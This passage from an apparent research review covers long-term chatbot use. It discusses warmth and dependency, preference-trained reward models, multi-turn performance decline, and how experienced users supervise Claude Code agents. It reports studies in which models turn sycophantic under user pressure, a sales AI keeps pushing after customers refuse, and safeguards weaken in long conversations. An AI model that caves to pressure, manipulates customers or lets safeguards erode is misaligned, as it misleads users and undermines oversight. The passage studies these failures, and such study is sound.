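The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed what Kirk and colleagues describe as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations also cover emotional topics. But in the table, 68% of people wanted the chatbot more and 41% liked it less. If the two changes were unrelated, 28% of people would show both by chance, which is more than the 23% who did. Liking and wanting moved together for most people. The classification also counts any rise or fall, however small, and the jump in sadness in the last week would have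 moved people into the "wanting rose" column.

How much someone wants company at the start may also matter. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. On average, chatting made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. But people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers only measured these attitudes, so wanting company may not be what made the chatbot seem humanlike.

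Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points, but they asked about this on the last day and did not check what people did afterwards. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI measured how long people actually spent with a chatbot. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Use averaged 5.3 minutes a day and changed little over the month, so the typical participant did roughly what the study required. A few used it far more, including one who averaged nearly 28 minutes a day.

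Heavier users ended the month more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for earlier dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing dependence could just as easily have led to longer use. People who used the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users, yet they ended up less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment removes any dependence the voice caused by keeping people talking, so the result doesn't show that an engaging voice is safer overall.

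### Comparing one session with a month

Kirk and colleagues' second trial, with 1,506 people, compared a month of conversation with a single session, but it may not directly show what the extra conversation adds. The odds of people saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. The effect of warmth on plans to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points after a month of chats, but only 1.3 points, and not statistically significant, a month after a single chat.

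But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. People willing to commit to four weeks of chats may have been more interested in chatbots from the start, or more conscientious, and conscientious people may also be more likely to say goodbye. We therefore can't conclude that the extra sessions doubled the odds.

The groups also differed in when they answered the question about future companionship. The month-long group answered on the day of their last chat, while the single-session group answered four weeks after their only one. A stronger answer from the month-long group could reflect more conversations or just more recent ones.

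The same problem affects the findings on wellbeing. Within the month-long trial, warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, although people felt slightly better straight after chatting with a warm version. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Both comparisons were randomised, but to test whether the emotional conversations did harm or just failed to help, the researchers had to compare the month-long group with the single-session group. The month-long group's emotional health was no different after emotional conversations and better after political ones. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm, but the comparison can't establish either.

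### Five days of relationship advice

Ratings rose almost throughout a shorter trial at Google DeepMind. Akbulut and colleagues analysed data from 992 people who had five daily conversations about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, a second group's did not, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, values and habits.

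After each session, participants picked one of seven pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the chatbot. In the group without personalisation, closeness rose by 0.15 of a step per session, and the rate in the other two groups did not differ reliably from this. The total rise from the first session to the fifth was 0.6 of a step, which is modest given that participants typically differed from one another by about two steps. Ratings of competence and usefulness also rose at similar rates in all three groups.

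Willingness to act on the chatbot's advice also increased in every group. It started lower in both personalised groups, and the questionnaire group then caught up somewhat faster. The memory group's low start is odd because its chatbot had nothing in memory on the first day. But that chatbot had the same written instructions about personalising its replies as the questionnaire group's. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the first-day gap, so the gap may have had little to do with the information the chatbot had about people.

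Ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's behaviour was did not change (p = .94). This is some evidence that participants were not simply becoming more generous with every questionnaire, because that should have raised this rating too. The evidence is weaker if the first ratings were already near the top of the scale.

The trial did not measure how good the chatbot's advice was, so the higher competence ratings cannot show whether people's trust in it became better calibrated. The chatbot without personalisation started afresh each day, so it had no obvious way of becoming more competent. People may have underrated it on Monday or overrated it on Friday. The topics might also explain the rise, if everyone discussed them in the order the paper numbers them. The first was to describe an ideal relationship and the last was to plan a difficult conversation, a more practical task in which a chatbot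 may be more helpful.

The trial included one test of *over-reliance*, which means accepting wrong suggestions. After the last session, participants listed uses for a paperclip, with a bonus for each valid one, and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of the suggested uses were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible uses. Because nobody took the test on the first day, it can't show whether five days of contact had made people less critical.

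All three groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can show the effect of personalisation but not the effect of five days of chatbot use. After the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts, and comfort with asking people had fallen in two of the three groups. A group that had spent the same five days thinking about difficult relationships without an AI might have changed in the same way. The question about chatbots also changed, from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini before the study to the one participants had just used.

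### Ratings that fall, rise or do both

The table below shows the changes in both trials. Only the directions of change can be compared, because Kirk and colleagues used 100-point scales and Akbulut and colleagues used much shorter ones.

| Rating | Trial | Change with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, warm versions | Kirk and colleagues | Fell 0.17 points a session |
| Engagingness, cold versions | Kirk and colleagues | Rose 0.19 points a session |
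| Feeling understood | Kirk and colleagues | Fell 1.7 points a week |
| Sadness when conversations end | Kirk and colleagues | Rose 1.9 points a week |
| Closeness | Akbulut and colleagues | Rose 0.15 points a session |
| Competence | Akbulut and colleagues | Rose 0.14 points a session |
| Usefulness | Akbulut and colleagues | Rose 0.14 points a session |
| Willingness to act on advice | Akbulut and colleagues | Rose 0.08 points a session |
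| Appropriateness | Akbulut and colleagues | No change |

No single correction could turn a first-session score into a long-term one. To predict engagingness at session 20 from the session 1 score, we would have to subtract about 3 points for a warm version and add 3 to 4 for a cold one. A correction that worked for engagingness would also be wrong for sadness or closeness.

The rise in closeness and the fall in feeling understood may reflect different stages of people's bond with the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues' trial ended after five sessions, while Kirk and colleagues first asked about feeling understood at the end of the first week. A bond that strengthened for a week and then weakened would produce these seemingly contradictory results. The trials also used different models and topics, so timing is only one possible explanation.

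Ratings can also dip and recover. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of the companion services Replika and Character.ai about their own AI companions. They then had 110 of these users chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1. In week one, people rated the new chatbot's intelligence almost the same as their own companion's. Its rating was 0.8 points lower than the companion's in week two, 0.5 lower in week three and 0.2 lower in week four. The gap was significantly wider in week two on 16 of the 22 measures.

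The novelty model can produce this dip and partial recovery if novelty fades quickly and familiarity builds slowly. Suppose novelty starts at 10 points and loses 90% of its strength each week, while familiarity starts at zero and closes 40% of its remaining gap to 10 points each week. The combined boost is then 10 points in week one, 5 in week two, 6.5 in week three and nearly 8 in week four. A researcher who compared only the first and last weeks would see a decline of about 2 points and miss the 5-point drop in week two.

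But from the second week on, the chatbot also received the text of earlier conversations, so people may have been reacting to how it used them. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and the recovery could partly reflect who stayed. Hwang and colleagues also extended their fitted curves and predicted that ratings of the new chatbot would match those of people's own companions after two to four more chats. Four weekly data points are too few to support this prediction. The curves are U-shaped and keep climbing, so the same equations would soon predict ratings for the new chatbot well above those of companions people had chosen themselves.

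There is stronger evidence that people's ratings of their own companion chatbots predicted their ratings of the new one. A first impression may therefore partly reflect someone's opinion of an earlier product. A researcher who counts only sessions within the study will miss this history, such as a participant's year of using Replika.

People may also change their minds because they learn how a system works. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults spent a month chatting with "Day", a chatbot instructed to present itself as a human friend. They averaged nine sessions and 3.4 hours of conversation. In some chats, hidden instructions made Day pursue one topic persistently, which people found pushy. In others, they made it act bored and change the subject, and one participant described it as having "a mind of its own". The researchers revealed these instructions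 in interviews afterwards, and a few minutes of explanation changed impressions that some participants had formed over the month. Some felt more in control, while others were disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. The participants were a small group of mostly young adults, so the study is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each was.

Records of ordinary use show smaller changes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and people in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Small talk became less common over time in most of the groups studied, as we would expect if a chatbot's social appeal wears off, but it was already rare and the decline was very small. Most other changes in what people talked about differed between Copilot and WildChat.

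### Preference ratings as training data

Changing ratings matter to developers, because they commonly train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters choose between two replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies with higher predicted rewards. In a standard version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

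where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. The more often raters choose the warm reply, the larger the difference in reward. If they would choose it less often after a month of daily use, the reward model gives warmth more credit than experienced users would.

Kirk and colleagues argue that this is happening, and that it may explain why current chatbots are so sociable and flattering. Their figures support the idea that early ratings exaggerate the appeal of warmth. The lead was 11 points in the first session, about one and a half times the month's average of 7.4 points and more than two and a half times the lead at the end.

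The warm versions were still rated more engaging than the cold ones at session 20, so a developer choosing between warm and cold on engagingness alone would have made the same choice using either the early or the later ratings. People found the moderately warm version (strength 0.5) the most engaging and rated the warmest one lower, so early preferences would not push a developer towards unlimited warmth.

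The effect also depends on what developers ask raters to judge. Raters who judged only helpfulness would have given warmth almost no advantage, early or late. The trial also differs from ordinary preference training, in which raters usually compare replies side by side instead of scoring a whole conversation with one chatbot. Raters who compare replies every day may no longer find warmth novel. Training one model on first-day preferences and another on preferences after a month would test the argument much more directly.

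Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale, and the median model from 2025 was about as warm as their own model at a strength of 0.28. Preference training could have caused the increase, or developers could have deliberately made their products friendlier.

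It is also unclear which part of the warm versions' behaviour people tired of. The steering vector made the model more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. In tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People may have tired of the flattery but not the friendliness, in which case a developer could keep the latter.

Collecting feedback for longer would not necessarily solve the problem. Many chatbots have buttons for liking or disliking a reply, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) argues that these are a poor guide to people's experience, partly because users see no result from pressing them. It also describes long-term chatbot use as more a habit than a search for the best way to use the system, so people who keep coming back are not necessarily satisfied. A developer who replaced first-day ratings with a measure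 of how much people wanted to return could still end up rewarding warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants who had used the warm versions for a month were more inclined to seek AI companionship, but their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had used the cold ones.

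## Model errors that short conversations do not reveal

People's ratings of a chatbot can change over a month while its behaviour stays about the same. A model's behaviour can also get worse during a single conversation, and someone who stops early will not see the decline. Rare errors are also less likely to appear in a short conversation, because it contains fewer responses.

### Rare errors and late failures

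The first section's arithmetic for random slips assumed that people notice every slip. If a model makes an error with probability $p$ in each turn and the user notices it with probability $q$, the chance of finding it at least once in $n$ turns is

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

If the error occurs in 1% of turns and users notice it half the time, the chance of finding it is about 2.5% in 5 turns, 22% in 50 and 63% in 200. Reaching 95% takes about 600 turns, or about 3,000 if users notice the error only one time in ten. For a given number of turns, the chance depends only on the product $pq$, so an error that is hard to recognise, as wrong advice often is, can be as difficult to find as one that seldom happens.

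Forty people with five turns each are together as likely to find a rare error as one person with 200 turns, so a developer can find such errors with many short tests.

This pooling stops working if the chance of an error changes during the conversation. Let $h_t$ be the chance of an error in turn $t$ when there has been none before. The chance of at least one error by turn $n$ is then

$$P(\text{error by turn } n) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

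Five-turn chats provide evidence about $h_1$ to $h_5$ but none about $h_{21}$. Suppose a model never makes the error in the first 20 turns and makes it in 1% of turns after that, and users again notice it half the time. The table compares two tests with the same total number of turns:

| | 1,000 five-turn chats | 100 fifty-turn chats |
|---|---|---|
| Total turns | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Turns after the twentieth | 0 | 3,000 |
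| Noticed errors expected, if the error can occur in any turn | 25 | 25 |
| Noticed errors expected, if it occurs only after turn 20 | 0 | 15 |

A tester who finds no errors in 1,000 five-turn chats can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such chats contain a noticeable error. But the tester would get the same result if the model failed in every conversation that reached turn 30, and running more five-turn chats would not reveal that failure.

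A set of 100 long chats covers fewer people and topics than 1,000 short ones. If a model is always wrong about one medicine, the error has ten times as many chances to appear in the short chats. Tests of long conversations are therefore useful alongside short tests but are a poor replacement for them.

### How long common tests are

Many widely used tests are too short to reveal errors that appear late in a conversation. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, has two turns per conversation. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Multi-IF, a test of whether models follow instructions, has three turns and that MT-Eval averages about seven. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data its creators described in 2024.

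MT-Bench's 160 turns would have an 80% chance of containing an error that occurs in 1% of turns, but they can't contain an error that begins at turn 20, because each conversation has only two turns. Chatbot Arena has far more votes than MT-Bench has turns, but those votes mostly reflect what people thought of a first reply.

Scores can drop even in conversations this short. The best model's score on Multi-IF fell from 87.7% in the first turn to 70.7% in the third, although the model also has more instructions to follow by then.

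### Sycophancy over five turns

Sycophancy may be more common later in a conversation, because a user who dislikes an answer can keep arguing. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote 390 scenarios that might lead a model to please the user. In one, a user who is anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating experimental results.

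Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the user and adapted its messages to the replies. Each conversation had five exchanges, which the paper counts as ten turns because it counts each message separately. A third model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored each conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4 (the most severe failure) and quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly.

Under an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether models respond well to people's feelings, in 110 other scenarios. A model could fail these by ignoring a feeling the user had shared, misrepresenting it, or overriding the user's own decision. For both kinds of failure, they recorded which reply contained the quoted sentence:

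| Failure | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | 6% | 17% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| Sycophancy, most severe score | 1% | 13% | 23% | 32% | 30% |
| Giving way to pressure | 2% | 15% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Biased first judgment | 17% | 18% | 16% | 21% | 28% |
| Poor response to feelings, ordinary prompt | 34% | 12% | 21% | 12% | 20% |
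| Poor response to feelings, accuracy prompt | 38% | 15% | 15% | 17% | 15% |

These percentages are shares of the failures, not the chance of failure in each reply. Across the eight models, 47% of the sycophancy conversations failed. Because only 6% of those failures came in the first reply, a test that stopped there would have measured a failure rate of about 3%.

This probably exaggerates how much a one-reply test would miss. The quoted sentence is the clearest failure, which is not always the first, so some conversations had probably started to go wrong earlier. The scoring rules also explain part of the pattern. A model can't give way to pressure before the user applies any, and one way to get the most severe score is to repeat a failure after the user pushes back. A first reply can still get that score if its main conclusion is the user's unsupported view, but these rules would keep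 the 1% figure low even if models did not get worse as conversations went on.

The researchers also planned for pressure to build, deciding in advance what the user would raise in each message and revising scenarios in which the pressure did not fully develop. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept the version it failed. Real users may apply less pressure, or apply most of it in their first message, so we can't infer from these results how often each reply fails in ordinary use.

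Scenarios designed to put more pressure on the models led to only slightly more failures. Models failed in 46.5% of scenarios with a calm user and trivial stakes, and in 48.6% of those with an insistent user and serious stakes. Perhaps the higher stakes also made models more careful, which offset the extra pressure. Or a few more turns of mild encouragement may be enough to make a model fail.

When the researchers retested three assistants with each of two other models as the simulated user, sycophancy rates stayed about the same. On the main set of labelled conversations, the judge agreed with human scorers at least as well as the scorers agreed with one another. But when the researchers ran the same sycophancy scenarios three times, only 49 to 62% of them, depending on the model, got the same pass or fail verdict each time. One long conversation is therefore weak evidence about a model,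 even if it is long enough for a late failure to occur.

### Therapy and sales conversations

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided mental health support to 50 simulated patients. It compared conversations of 20 and 40 messages, or about 10 and 20 turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the patients, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, such as clinical competence and the relationship with the patient. No model averaged 4 or higher in the shorter conversations, and scores fell considerably on all five criteria in the longer ones.

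The longer conversations may have scored worse because they had more replies in which something could go wrong, even if the later replies were no worse than the earlier ones. The judge gave one set of scores for each whole conversation. If each reply had a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, 40% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one, compared with 64% of twenty-turn conversations. Scoring the first and second halves separately would help show whether the models deteriorated. Either way, a patient who talks for longer is likely to have a worse experience than the shorter test suggests.

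The simulated patients may also have made the task easier than real ones would. Psychologists who worked on the study found that the simulated patients shared information quickly and accepted suggestions right away. One psychologist thought most of the dialogues fostered dependency because the model supplied all the solutions without first asking for the patient's ideas, a pattern that would not be visible in a single helpful suggestion.

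A sales study with real customers found a similar difference between single replies and whole conversations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, studied an AI consultant that sold matchmaking services to parents of unmarried adults in China. They cut 21 successful conversations by human sellers at a total of 50 points and had the AI write the next reply. Compared with the human sellers' replies, the AI's won 19 times, lost 19 times and tied 12 times. The AI's replies scored higher on empathy and relevance but lower on naturalness.

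The AI did worse when it had to run the whole conversation. On a five-point scale for *pacing* (judging when to move towards a sale and when to hold back), Claude Opus 4.6 gave the AI an average of 1.6 and the human sellers 2.4. In 6 of the 10 AI conversations, the AI kept pushing after the customer had turned it down at least three times. In 7, it followed an expression of sympathy immediately with a link to buy. A fourth sales pitch may be well written, and a judge who sees only that message cannot know that it is the fourth.

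This comparison is very small, and the two groups were selected differently. All five human conversations came from completed sales, while the researchers chose the AI conversations because customers had engaged with them a lot. None of the AI conversations led to a sale, but this is almost no evidence that the AI sold less effectively than people. Only about 0.5% of the human sellers' conversations led to a sale, so ten typical human conversations would also have produced none about 95% of the time.

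Better evidence suggests that pacing is worth measuring. In 60 other conversations, all conducted by human sellers, each extra point on the pacing score was associated with about three times the odds of a sale, after adjustment for the number of messages. But better pacing might not cause more sales, because willing buyers may make any seller's pacing look good.

The single-reply test also gave the AI an advantage, because a successful human seller had handled the conversation up to that point. When the AI ran the conversation by itself, it had to build on its own earlier replies.

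### How an early assumption persists

A model's earlier replies are part of the text it uses to write the next one. Suppose someone asks for a dinner menu for six people. Without asking what they eat, the model suggests a menu built around roast lamb. The user mentions that two guests are vegetarian, and the model adds a side dish. When the user says that the oven is broken, the model suggests frying the lamb. Each reply deals with the latest message, but the menu is still based on an assumption from the first turn. If the user had given all the details at the start, the model might have suggested a vegetable curry.

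The best-known experiment on this problem is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban and colleagues. They split 600 instructions from six kinds of task into pieces. Fifteen models received each instruction whole in one message, in pieces in one message, or in pieces over several turns. With repeated runs, the experiment produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

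One of the models, Phi-4, kept 99% of its usual performance when it got all the pieces of information at once, but only 62% when they came over several turns. The broken-up wording therefore did little harm, and the drop came from spreading the information out. Performance fell by an average of 39% across all the models. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) summarises the explanation as models trying to answer too early and then relying too heavily on earlier turns that might contain errors.

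*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined this explanation by removing models' earlier replies from the conversation. When users revealed maths problems piece by piece, models did worse if those replies stayed in. In one case, a model invented a detail and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer. In another, a model's earlier faulty reasoning led it to conclude that a problem was impossible.

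Newer models have a similar problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), simulated users added details, changed them or switched to a different request. Accuracy fell to as much as about 30% below its single-turn level. DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the largest drops, on a set of database questions. In conversations of three to seven turns, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse as the researchers combined more kinds of change. On programming tasks, several models reached their limit of 100 tool calls (actions such as running a program) before they finished.

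Later requests can also damage work that was already correct. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed 542 programming tasks through eight turns, with a new requirement in each. In 40 to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the program lost some behaviour that had worked earlier. Most losses followed requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs, and later turns rarely repaired them. A user who checked the program only after the first turn would not have seen these losses. The six models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, so the rates may be lower for current models.

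### How earlier instructions lose influence

A model can also lose track of something the user said earlier. In one of Ye and colleagues' tasks, the user complains early in the conversation about cat hair on the couch. After more than 40 turns about other things, the user asks for flower recommendations for the home. A model that recommends lilies, which are poisonous to cats, has failed to take the user's cat into account.

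The researchers wrote 209 tasks of this kind in Chinese, with 12 to 76 turns each. They based the tasks on failures in real chatbot conversations and added turns that could not change the right answer. Software graded one type of task, and a panel of three language models graded the other five. The best of 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41% of its answers. Its answers were often nearly right, since it earned 77% of the available credit when partly correct answers counted.

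The 41% does not measure the effect of length. The researchers chose the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because models found them difficult, and their main results do not compare these tasks with short versions. The individual mistakes are more informative. After a user had changed a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an outdated one. Its own earlier replies still contained the old prices, which interfered with its use of the new one. Models also took words such as "it" to refer to something in a recent message when the user meant something from over 20 turns before.

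Not every failure comes from forgetting. In one task, Grok 4.5 took the user's cat into account and correctly treated lilies as toxic, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats, an error that a reminder about the cat would not have prevented.

Ye and colleagues found that deleting a model's old replies helped with some tasks and hurt others. Without those replies, the model was less likely to drift from the current prices and other values, but more likely to miss a detail that the user had mentioned in passing. The old replies may have kept the detail prominent by repeating it.

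### How the user's statements add up

A user's messages also accumulate, so by the fifth turn of a disagreement the conversation may contain five statements of their view, several reasons to sympathize with the user, and any concessions the model has made. Repeating a claim does not make it more likely to be true, but it gives the model more text that favors agreement.

Concessions matter because the user can build on them. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed their simulated users to do this by asking for a specific sentence to put in an email or report if a model partly gave in. Suppose a user says that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model might first say that the motive is unknown, then agree that the delay "could look deliberate", and finally write a complaint that calls it deliberate. The complaint differs less from the second reply than from the first.

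Clear instructions can prevent many of these failures. With system prompt instructions to put accuracy first and change position only for new evidence, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27% to 3%. The remaining failures were just as concentrated in the later replies. These instructions also made models colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded poorly to feelings in 42% of the relevant scenarios, up from 5.5%. Instructions to be warm as well as accurate avoided this problem in all four models the researchers tried them on, but prevented fewer cases of sycophancy. The researchers had also tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere.

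Researchers have reduced the other problems too. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, added a program that rewrites the user's messages as explicit, complete instructions before the model answers. This significantly reduced the loss of performance, and they argue that the problem is a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained a model that saw a task in pieces, using a copy that saw the whole task at once as its teacher. The trained models, all fairly small, reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance. The harm from longer conversations is therefore not fixed. But developers need long conversations to check whether such a repair has worked, because a short test may give the same result before and after it.

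### Errors that build up outside the conversation

Starting a new session removes the old conversation, but if the user carries over a document, any errors in it remain. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with 20 editing steps, each in a separate session. The steps came in pairs that should cancel out, such as splitting a set of accounts into files by category and then merging the files. After each pair, software compared the result with the original, so the test needed no simulated user or model judge.

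The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average over 20 steps. The errors were sparse but severe. Python programs were the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly.

A short test would have ranked some models wrongly. After two steps, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20, GPT-5 was at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%. Damage accumulated over the long test, but neither model got worse faster as the work went on, so there was no sign of a failure that starts late. If each model had kept losing the same share of what remained in every pair of steps as it did in the first two, GPT-5 would have ended at 41% and Kimi K2.5 at 39%. Both did better than that, perhaps because the parts that were easiest to damage went first.

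### Safeguards in long conversations

Failures that appear late in a conversation matter most when someone is in danger. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

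OpenAI can study far more real conversations than outside researchers can, and it had little reason to exaggerate this problem. But in the statement it did not say how often safeguards failed or after how many turns. In October 2025 the company reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. This suggests improvement, but the figure comes from OpenAI's own test and does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

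The therapy conversations in *MindEval* can't fill this gap, because Pombal and colleagues left out patients at immediate risk of harming themselves. In early trials with such patients, the models, including those playing the patients, either responded safely every time or refused to continue. Simulated users may therefore be poorly suited to finding failures of safeguards, since a model with its own safety training may refuse to keep playing a person in crisis long enough for another model's safeguards to weaken.

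### Corrections, and failures that come at once

A longer conversation also gives the user more chances to correct a mistake. None of the eight models in the sycophancy study broke the rule that a model should change its position in response to new evidence, under either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. For example, a model that has called a colleague's motive for a delay unproven should revise that view if the user produces a verified admission from the colleague. A model's willingness to change its answer can therefore help a user who has evidence, but it can also harm one who is merely persistent.

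Models seem less able to tell good corrections from bad ones when the user offers no evidence. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical questions. Models that had first declined to choose an answer switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, which reached 50% in some cases. When a model switches equally often to both, the share of its switches that are to right answers depends on how often the user is right, so it would be 80% for a doctor whose suggestions are right 80% of the time but 30% for a patient whose suggestions are right 30% of the time. Longer conversations may thus improve the answers for people who already know a lot about the subject and make them worse for those who most need help.

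Many failures also appear immediately. In the *FIGS* results, 34 to 38% of the poor responses to feelings were in the first reply, several times the share for sycophancy. If someone shares a fear and gets only a checklist, the problem is already visible. The failures scored as most severe usually came later, but under the scoring rules, only a model that repeated the failure after the user had said more could receive that score.

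Real chatbot logs also contain many errors that have little to do with length. Ye and colleagues compared their list of long-conversation failures with 1,354 real conversations that had a substantive problem, and 47.5% matched. Most of the others involved problems such as false statements, gaps in knowledge or tools that did not work. The researchers drew these conversations from a pool of likely failures, so the percentage does not describe chatbot use in general. But developers who tested only long conversations would spend much of their effort on errors they could have found with a single question.

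## How people check AI agents as they gain experience

In a conversation with an AI system, people usually read each reply before they send the next message. When they use an AI agent, they have to judge a finished result and a record of the actions behind it, such as the files the agent opened and the commands and tests it ran. Reading the whole record can take longer than they are willing to spend, so they have to choose what to inspect.

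Even routine work can give users a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for programming and other computer work. On average, one message from the user led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, before any checking. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so they had not made most of the technical choices they would need to check.

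If one of an agent's 100 actions contains a mistake and the user has time to check ten, picking ten at random gives a 10% chance of finding it. A user who knows that the agent tends to make mistakes when it changes database settings can have a much better chance by checking those actions first. Running the finished program may reveal the mistake without any reading, but only if the mistake affects something the user tries.

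### Long tasks and long experience

How long an agent works on one request is separate from how much experience its user has. A person who has used an agent for 750 sessions of one-minute edits knows it well but has never had to review work that took it an afternoon.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of Claude Code, found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The longest turns grew much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Users therefore learned to check Claude Code mostly from short turns.

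These times also differ from the task lengths that METR, a research organisation, uses to measure what AI models can do. METR counts how long a task would take a skilled person, while Anthropic counted how long the agent ran. An agent may finish a five-hour human task in much less time, leaving its user with five hours' worth of decisions to check.

Longer tasks may get less supervision however experienced the user is. Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also give agents harder tasks. The percentages are upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human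 involvement when they had none.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it continue without asking. In the February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

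The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least about five sessions a day. These unusually heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience: new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company also suggests that experienced users may have developed better instincts for when to intervene. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder emphasizes how small the change is, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled from a low level, but even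 experienced users left more than nine in ten turns uninterrupted.

The same figures are compatible with people checking less. Suppose users interrupt 21% of turns when approval is automatic and 1% when they approve each action, and that experience never changes either rate. If 20% of turns have automatic approval, the overall interruption rate is

$$0.2 \times 21\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 5\%$$

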